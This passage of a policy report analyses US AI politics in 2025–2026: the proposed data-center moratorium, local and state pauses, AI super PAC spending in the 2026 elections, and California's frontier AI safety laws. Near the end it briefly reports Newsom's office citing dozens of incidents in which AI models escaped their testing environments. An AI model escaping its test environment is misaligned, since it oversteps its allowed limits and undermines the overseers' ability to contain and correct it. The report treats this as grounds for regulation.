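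- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. No Congress can bind a later one, so a future Congress could lift the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, but it would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Just as 41 senators can block the moratorium now, 41 could keep it in place once it was law, and they could demand a safety law in exchange for their votes.

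The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage to any country without comparable laws. The ban would apply only to hardware intended for AI data centers or for training or running AI models at scale, so a foreign office could still buy American laptops. It would also cover resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country.

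Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez justified the bill mainly by the dangers of AI itself. It opens with 16 findings, most of them about what executives and scientists have said or done about AI, including Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Only one finding, about a Meta data center in Louisiana, mentions electricity.

### How the moratorium spread

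Local governments and environmental groups had acted before Sanders did. The main events came in this order:

- August 2025. Towns and counties began to pass temporary bans, including some in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina, according to Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.
- October 23, 2025. Food & Water Watch called for a nationwide halt, as Western Water reported in *Environmental group seeks pause on new data centers* (2025).
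- December 2025. More than 230 groups wrote to Congress with the same demand, according to Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). Sanders became the first member of Congress to support it.
- March 2026. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill.
- April 2026. Maine's legislature voted for a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.
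- June 4, 2026. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.
- June 24, 2026. Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey moderate who leads the Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee, came out for a national moratorium.
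- July 14, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium to take effect.
- August 2026. Most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you*. Candidates of both parties also backed state pauses. Besides the Republicans Mike Rogers and Stacy Garrity, they included Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio, who wanted a "conditional moratorium", according to Axios.

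Hochul issued an executive order instead of signing the legislature's bill. Her order places a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. The legislature had set the threshold at 20 megawatts. Some lawmakers still considered her order too weak in December, when a stricter bill was on its way to her desk, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

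### Did Sanders cause the spread?

Sanders may have changed the debate by making a fringe demand respectable. He may instead have joined local opposition that would have spread without him. Or he and the local activists may have responded separately to rising electricity bills.

The dates rule out one version of the first explanation, because the revolt started about four months before his endorsement. But most of the growth came afterward. Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, including regulations as well as moratoria. That works out to:

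monthly growth = (600 ÷ 28)^(1/12) ≈ 1.29, or 29 percent a month

If the total had been growing that fast all along, it would have been about 10 in August 2025 (28 ÷ 1.29⁴). A much higher August figure would mean the spread sped up after Sanders and the 230 groups spoke out, while a figure near 10 would suggest they made little difference to the pace. Even if the spread clearly sped up, we couldn't tell whether Sanders, the groups or a change in electricity prices caused it.

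Politicians' stated reasons favor the other two explanations. Hochul said data centers threatened to "hike up utility bills" and use up natural resources (Washington Examiner, *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*, 2026). Pallone wanted a moratorium until Congress could protect "air, water, and power bills" (Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). He told his committee to take the "political groundswell" seriously (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup*, 2026). Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, called for a statewide moratorium after meeting people living near a proposed OpenAI site. Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, said he would support local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire" (Newsweek,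 *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

None of them credited Sanders in these statements, but this proves little, because a moderate Democrat or a Republican has good reason not to. Their comments about angry residents are more informative, particularly Marshall's, since a Kansas Republican is unlikely to look to Sanders for permission.

Bill language can be better evidence of influence than speeches, because a drafter may copy a text without mentioning its source. The New York legislature's bill applied to data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to WinBuzzer's *New York Lawmakers Pass Roadblock For New Data Centers* (2026), and Sanders's bill uses the same figure. But both could have taken such a round number from somewhere else. Federal approval of AI products and shared wealth are more distinctive parts of Sanders's bill, and a state could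 write its own version of either. New York's bill instead amends environmental and utility law, and Hochul told officials to study the effects on the grid, water, air quality and the state's climate goals.

New York also had precedents. Hochul signed a moratorium on cryptocurrency mining in 2022 over similar concerns about water and energy, and her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo, had halted fracking for natural gas, according to the New York Post's *NY set to pass one-year pause on data centers* (2026). The state also gave up little with the new moratorium because it had hardly any large data centers, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*.

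That last fact counts against the explanation based on electricity bills. Power costs rose by as much as 267 percent over five years in some areas with many data centers, according to an analysis that Noor cites. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid by May 2026, but unbuilt data centers can't have raised the state's bills. Proposed projects may therefore explain the revolt better than actual bills do. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) reports that most new data centers are going to rural areas, which would help explain why conservative counties joined in.

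A researcher could test this by comparing counties that have proposed projects but stable prices with counties that have rising prices but no projects. To look for Sanders's effect, the researcher could check whether, among counties with proposed projects, those where he did well in the 2020 primaries acted sooner after his endorsement. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

The evidence best fits a local revolt that Sanders joined early. He had more influence in Congress. On November 17, 2026, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected Democrats urged the House to pass the bill Sanders had written with Ocasio-Cortez, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which helps decide what reaches the House floor. But Food & Water Watch hosted the event,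 and it might have found another sponsor for the bill if Sanders had refused.

### Did moderates take up a softer version?

In March, Leicht claimed that no moderate was offering a gentler version of the data-center moratorium. Within four months, that was no longer true. Pallone, one of the most powerful moderates in the House, proposed a moratorium that would have ended once data centers stopped harming the environment and raising bills, with no conditions about AI products or jobs. Hochul ordered one that lasts a year and exempts smaller sites. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) described her order as a bridge between moderates like her and progressives like Sanders.

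Pallone also used the demand for a moratorium to bargain for a milder measure. By late July he was threatening a national moratorium unless Congress agreed to strong rules for data centers, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026). Some people in the industry took the trend seriously. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Long and Webb that companies feared the precedent more than the New York order itself. Caleb Max, who heads an AI trade association, said things would get "a lot worse" unless the industry acted quickly.

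A middle position on data centers is now common. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that 61 of 393 winners of congressional races supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government, while another 246 supported regulation or allowing construction under certain conditions. The second group would probably exist without the moratorium proposal, even though it is what a helpful radical flank should produce. Before the Sanders bill, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced legislation in February to make data centers supply their own power, and technology companies had signed a pledge at the White House in early March to shield customers from higher bills.

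The demand for a moratorium may even have kept moderates from passing a law. Pallone's announcement overshadowed a committee vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bipartisan bill to stop companies from passing the cost of new power infrastructure on to other customers, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. Senate Democrats later blocked a version by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, according to Husted's office. Trump had said he would sign it. Democrats may have objected to the bill itself, or they may have held out for more because a moratorium had come to seem possible. In that case, radicals helped prevent a modest law and may get nothing in return, since Trump would probably veto a stricter one.

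Hawley went further than most moderates in November, when he urged Republicans to back a moratorium before they lost their majority. Newsweek presented his appeal as a response to the party's election losses. Voters had also just considered 41 local ballot measures on data centers, so he could tell the issue was popular without hearing it from Sanders.

Leicht's prediction has held up better for limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Moderates support testing and audits, which pursue the same broad goal as Sanders's ban by softer means. But Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing a year before Sanders announced the ban, so the ban can't have made their proposal possible. No moderate in Congress has prominently proposed a shorter or narrower version of the ban. The closest proposal is a plan for waits of 60 to 90 days from Amodei, a chief executive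 with his own history of warnings.

Leicht also predicted that if moderates took anything from the radicals, they would adopt the popular complaints and leave catastrophic risk aside. He was right, except that he was thinking mostly of jobs, while Pallone and Hochul talked about electricity and water.

### Does success on data centers carry over?

If enough places refuse data centers, AI companies will have less computing power and may develop new models more slowly. A few local bans won't have that effect, because developers can build in the next county or state. New York's order does little to slow the industry, for the same reason that it was easy to sign. Nearly 600 local measures could add up to a serious obstacle, but many are regulations that still allow construction.

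So far, the milder state moratoria have also dropped the demand for AI safety in Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill, which would let construction resume only after a safety law passes. Hochul's moratorium lasts a year, while her officials write rules about power, water and pollution. An AI company could follow all of those rules and still train any model it liked.

It may be easier to move voters from data centers to catastrophic risk than to move legislation the same way. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. One sequence worked with all four groups, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It started with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to the attack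 on Hugging Face, and only then raised the possibility of catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond this way, and people who agree with a message may not act on it.

A larger British trial suggests why the order matters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100. This supports starting with data centers, but it also suggests that many people who join because of electricity bills will leave before the discussion reaches superintelligence.

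If Pallone becomes chair of Energy and Commerce in 2027, as expected, he could test the connection by making independent testing of AI models one condition for letting data-center construction continue. But the rules he described in July were about the data centers themselves.

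## What elections and campaign money show about support for AI safety

Officials like Pallone and Hochul took up data-center moratoria partly because they saw how angry voters were. Politicians will support limits on AI models more readily if they think the position wins votes, or at least doesn't lose them any. In 2025 some of the industry's richest investors set out to convince them that it would lose votes. The 2026 elections were an expensive and badly designed test of that claim. The results gave politicians little reason to fear the industry's money, but they don't show that supporting AI safety won anyone a seat.

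### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The network works through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones.

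Public First started a few months later to oppose it and to support stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is one of its leaders. It has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, but stipulated that the money could not go to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That condition may matter less than it appears to, because a restricted gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. In a single quarter, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That sum may have come from other donors, whom a nonprofit of this kind doesn't have to name.

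Several smaller groups also took part. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded You Can Push Back, which supports AI regulation. Tech workers backed the Guardrails Alliance, which wants strong safety rules and protections for workers. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported Republicans.

Not every race can be read as a vote for or against safety rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had said AI needed regulation, because its main goal was to replace state laws with a federal policy. Public First supported two candidates in Texas who had little public record on AI, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

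The advertisements often avoided mentioning AI too. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to their industries. Voters could see these ads repeatedly without learning that they had anything to do with AI.

Other politicians knew who had paid. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the committees were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wanted lawmakers to expect attacks if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

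### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI transparency law, and was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. In November 2025 the network pledged to stop him. It then spent about $8.1 million against him and criticized him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that contracts with the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had quit over those contracts.

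Groups that favored AI regulation spent more than twice as much to help Bores. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put their total at more than $18 million. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that the two main networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent $21.3 million on Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $13 million for Public First, though other published figures range from $12 million to $15 million. You Can Push Back and smaller groups spent the rest of the pro-regulation total.

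Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). The Information put the gap at 5,000 votes, which implies that roughly 125,000 people voted and about 44,000 chose Bores. Outside groups therefore spent around $400 in his favor for every vote he received.

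A week before the vote, Bores (2026) wrote that a victory would show other leaders that "running on these issues is viable". His defeat doesn't show that it isn't viable, because a Democrat in the district who wanted AI regulation could reasonably have picked either him or Lasher. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a data-center moratorium. Together the two men won 74 percent of the vote.

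### Why he lost

The attack ads may have decided the race, since persuading just 2,500 people to vote for Lasher instead of Bores would account for the whole margin. Kovacevich dismissed the safety groups' efforts to find good news in the result as spin on a defeat.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, thinks the ads helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him close to a seat in Congress. But Bores also benefited from $18 million of spending in his favor and months of campaigning. Most unknown candidates with that much support rise in the polls, whether or not anyone attacks them.

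The safety money also created a problem for Bores. Once Anthropic-linked groups were paying for so much of the campaign, he could no longer present himself simply as the industry's victim. Fortune (2026) reported that in a debate in early June, Lasher suggested Bores would be beholden to the technology companies helping him. After winning, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be taking his "cues from either of you".

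Lasher's ordinary advantages may be enough to explain the result. Governor Hochul and Lasher's former boss, Nadler, endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with $10 million. He campaigned on issues like housing and affordability, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and Rogelberg noted that people had expected him to win. The ads for and against Bores may have largely offset each other. Nobody has published a comparison of similar voters who did and didn't see them, so how much either set of ads mattered is a guess.

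It matters more whether the defeat frightened other politicians. Carson called it "a tactical defeat" for his side but a strategic victory, because safety groups had shown how much they could raise. He would be expected to say that, so Leading the Future's behavior is better evidence. Its election-night statement didn't mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate this way. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the network should have supported Bores because Lasher might do more damage to the industry.

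Other sponsors of state AI bills also did well. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He criticized AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won on the same day Bores lost. Manny Rutinel, who wrote an AI bill in Colorado, won a Democratic primary for Congress and then unseated a Republican in November. These are only a few races, and neither man faced anything like the $8 million campaign against Bores. Still, the industry has made only one serious attempt to punish a sponsor, which gives other legislators little reason to fear it, whatever a second attempt might achieve.

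### North Carolina: Sanders against the safety money

The March primary in North Carolina's fourth district was an even worse test of support for AI safety, because Sanders and a Public First super PAC backed rival candidates. That super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent $1.62 million to help the incumbent, Valerie Foushee. Sanders promoted his data-center moratorium while campaigning in Durham with her challenger, Nida Allam, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

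Allam made the AI safety money supporting Foushee a campaign issue. She opposed a proposed data center in the town of Apex and accused Foushee's AI backers of trying to clean up their image. In the last days of the campaign, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the American military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model. The Intercept (2026) reported that Allam's final ad criticized Foushee for benefiting from a super PAC tied to Anthropic.

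Foushee led by just over 1,000 votes with 99 percent of results in, according to Michigan Public's *North Carolina Rep. Valerie Foushee holds narrow lead over challenger Nida Allam* (2026), and Allam conceded the next day. The $1.62 million could easily have made the difference in a race that close, but so could Iran or a few more visits from well-known progressives, which some people told The Intercept might have helped Allam.

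Sanders's support therefore did not win Allam the seat, but challengers rarely beat incumbents, and nobody knows how she would have done without him. Someone who voted mainly out of fear of superintelligence would have struggled to choose, because Sanders, who later proposed banning it, supported Allam, while the committee created to elect advocates of AI regulation supported Foushee.

### The November results

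The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race in November. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Stan reported that they spent $4.8 million, while AI spending on her behalf was nearly $4.1 million by another count. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

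The lower count comes from Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks political spending by technology companies. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had together supported the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, spending $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning toward one party.

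Most of that losing money had nothing to do with AI. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million, about 86 percent of the $74.7 million, trying to keep one Democrat, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, out of the Senate. AI groups mostly stayed out of close general election races, which had received only 5 percent of their direct spending by late October, Sledge found. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42 percent of it on the fight over Bores.

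White's list makes it possible to separate AI groups' spending from other spending. These groups were active in nine of the twelve races, and the amounts below include what they spent on the same candidates in primaries.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
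| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
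| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future lost both of its races here, while the groups that want stronger rules put about $2.5 million behind winners and just under $1 million behind a loser. These results are weak evidence of support for AI safety because the candidates' parties alone would have predicted the winner in all eight races between a Democrat and a Republican. The Democrat won each time, whether the Republican was backed by Public First, as in Alabama, or by Leading the Future, as in South Carolina. In Nebraska, the Republican beat an independent.

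### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future had a much better record before November. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The other, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

Committees can build a winning record by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. In March, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, both of whom had Trump's endorsement. Each won a Texas primary with more than half the vote. Transformer observed that such victories sound impressive to people who don't follow Texas politics closely. Public First put more of its early money into closer contests, where it was more likely to lose but had a better chance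 of changing the result.

The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which both AI networks resemble, shows how large this effect can be. After the election its spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted slightly differently and divided the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Its overall rate is therefore:

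win rate = (74 ÷ 92) × 100% + (18 ÷ 92) × 56% ≈ 91%

If Fairshake had chosen sides in the competitive races by flipping a coin, it would have expected to win nine of them and finish with an overall win rate of 90 percent. A committee whose ads had no effect could therefore have achieved nearly the same win rate as Fairshake.

A landslide creates the opposite problem, because one national cause can defeat dozens of candidates at once. Democrats flipped Senate seats in states as different as Maine and Texas. Stan reported that most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in the closest races lost, and they would probably have lost without AI money on either side. Treating each defeat as separate evidence against the industry would count the same national swing several times.

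Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had reason to be pleased, but the candidate it spent the most on had lost, as had the Republican it backed in Alabama. After Bores's defeat, Leading the Future had said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

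### Did AI decide any votes?

AI was a growing issue in 2026, but a minor one for most voters. Blue Rose Research, Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other, yet Rogelberg reported in June that it still ranked 29th. That was before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September, so it had probably climbed by November. It would have needed to climb a long way to compete with the Iran war and rising costs, the causes that *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) identified.

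Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gave data centers more credit, arguing that anger over them helped Democrats win. The two accounts are compatible, because voters who blame a data center for their electricity bill are worried about rising costs, and a pollster might record their main concern as prices, AI or the environment, depending on the question. Andrews used that anger in her nickname for her opponent, and Brown used it when he called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", as Forward Blue's *The Blue Wave and What Comes Next* (2026) noted. Neither phrase was about the risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

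Republicans Mike Rogers and Roger Marshall both lost their races despite opposing data centers. Rogers had backed a pause on building them in Michigan, and Marshall had said he would support local moratoria in Kansas. Voters may not have believed them, or may have cared more about Trump.

The Michigan race is the closest to a test of public support for pausing AI itself, because El-Sayed campaigned for a pause and won. His victory shows that a candidate can support a pause and still win, but not that the position helped him. Democrats also won Senate seats that day in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, which are all more conservative than Michigan. In such a good year for his party, El-Sayed could have lost several points for supporting a pause and still won.

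Comparing him with other Democrats in Michigan would give a better estimate. If he did worse than they did among voters who knew about the pause, and no worse among the rest, the pause probably lost him votes. For data centers, researchers could check whether Democrats gained more in counties with a proposed site than in similar counties without one.

### Forty-one local votes

Local ballot measures provide clearer evidence than candidate races because people vote on the policy itself. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures on data centers in 10 states on November 3. Voters sided against the data centers in 40 of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

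A good year for Democrats can't easily explain such a lopsided result. People also remained opposed when they voted on a real project or rule, which addresses the usual doubt about polls, that people agree to things they wouldn't vote for. But the places that voted weren't typical. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents are already angry enough to organize, so the result can't be applied to towns where nobody has objected or where officials have welcomed the tax revenue.

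The measures are also weak evidence about support for AI safety, because data center opponents complained about utility bills, water and air pollution. Voting against a data center now looks politically safe in most places where the issue is contested. There is no comparable evidence that voting to license frontier AI is politically safe, let alone voting to ban superintelligence.

### When public opinion becomes policy

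Even a position with broad support can fail to become law. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known case for pessimism in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. When 80 percent of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. If AI rules followed the same pattern, mandatory testing would have slightly less than an even chance despite its popularity, before accounting for Trump's veto.

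Gilens and Page then compared the influence of people with middle incomes, people in the top tenth and organized interest groups. They measured the groups' position on each proposal as:

alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

Here *F* is the number of groups in favor and *O* is the number opposed. A group with only a mild preference counts as half. Affluent people's views and the groups' alignment both predicted what the government did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for these, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

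Critics accept Gilens and Page's data but dispute their conclusion. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017) that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time, a small advantage. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical model could miss real influence by the middle class because the two groups' opinions are so similar. The public may therefore have more power than Gilens and Page believed, but their finding that most changes the public supports fail doesn't depend on the disputed model.

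The formula for interest groups also suggests that Public First could matter without winning elections, by changing companies' positions. Suppose six AI companies oppose a testing law and none supports it. The alignment is ln 1 − ln 7, or about −1.9. If three of them change sides, it becomes ln 4 − ln 4, or zero, and a legislator can no longer say that the industry is against the bill. Something like this happened in 2026. Politico reported that OpenAI had begun to support mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, and Carson claimed that pressure from his super PACs had led the company to distance itself from Leading the Future. The White House was also becoming more interested in testing at the time, so OpenAI may have had other reasons.

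In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an account that is more hopeful for the public. He studied rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid little attention, because lawmakers deferred to their expertise and left the details to small working groups. These advantages helped managers much less on issues that voters followed closely, such as executive pay, because politicians then had to worry about looking too friendly to business.

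Leading the Future's campaign fits Culpepper's argument fairly well. The network had most to gain if Congress replaced state laws while few people were watching. Instead, it spent $8 million on one Manhattan primary, which made its role a national story, and then retreated to safe seats. Sledge quoted Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen as saying the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If Culpepper is right, the industry's money will have the least influence on the issue that voters notice most.

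That issue is still data centers. Rules for frontier AI are more like the takeover rules in his book, because they are technical and most voters will never read them. No county will hold a referendum on who chooses a company's auditor or what the auditor may inspect, and the companies' lawyers know far more about such questions than most members of Congress.

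## Which AI safety laws passed, and who got them passed

California, New York and Illinois have already passed technical rules of this kind for frontier AI. None of the legislators who sponsored them had a following nearly as large as Sanders's. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who ran for president in 2024, could not get his main AI bill through a legislature that his own party controls.

The three laws mostly require disclosure. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders's superintelligence bill. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three governors signed before Sanders announced his ban in September 2026, so the ban can't have helped these laws pass.

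### Scott Wiener's two bills in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored both of California's main attempts at an AI safety law. His first bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). It would have required developers to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled and to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). Wiener had already compromised on enforcement when lawmakers replaced the new state division proposed in an early version with a board inside an existing agency (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

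Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose own company it would have regulated. Its opponents included most of the technology industry and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. The legislature passed it anyway, but Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill ignored smaller models that might prove just as dangerous and applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large ones. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

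Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the question. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the industry could not easily dismiss the group as alarmist. In June 2025 it recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and warned that competition between companies was undermining safety, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

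Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed those recommendations. Large developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who disclose dangers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Unlike SB 1047, it does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down.

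The companies' positions changed too. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, was the first major developer to endorse SB 53, and Meta called the finished law "a positive step". But TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and some of the largest companies spent millions on a late effort against it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

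Newsom's complaint about strict standards helps explain why he changed his mind, since SB 53 mostly required developers to describe their precautions. SB 53 also leaves out smaller models, so his objection about them can't explain the change. He had also received the evidence he asked for, and the leading developers were no longer united in opposition. These changes all came within a year, so nobody can say which was decisive.

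Newsom set up the expert group in response to SB 1047, and the group's report shaped the law he signed. This is the best evidence among these cases that a failed bill can lead to a weaker one that passes. It is weaker evidence that the famous endorsers mattered, because Newsom might have commissioned the same report even if Hinton and Musk had not endorsed the bill.

California has since moved back toward the bill Newsom vetoed. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that they would add to conflicting standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

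In November his administration recommended much more. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set mandatory safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and have the power to order an immediate shutdown. SB 1047 would only have required companies to be able to shut down their own models. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, also had political reasons to look tough on AI by then. He leaves office in January, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

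### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

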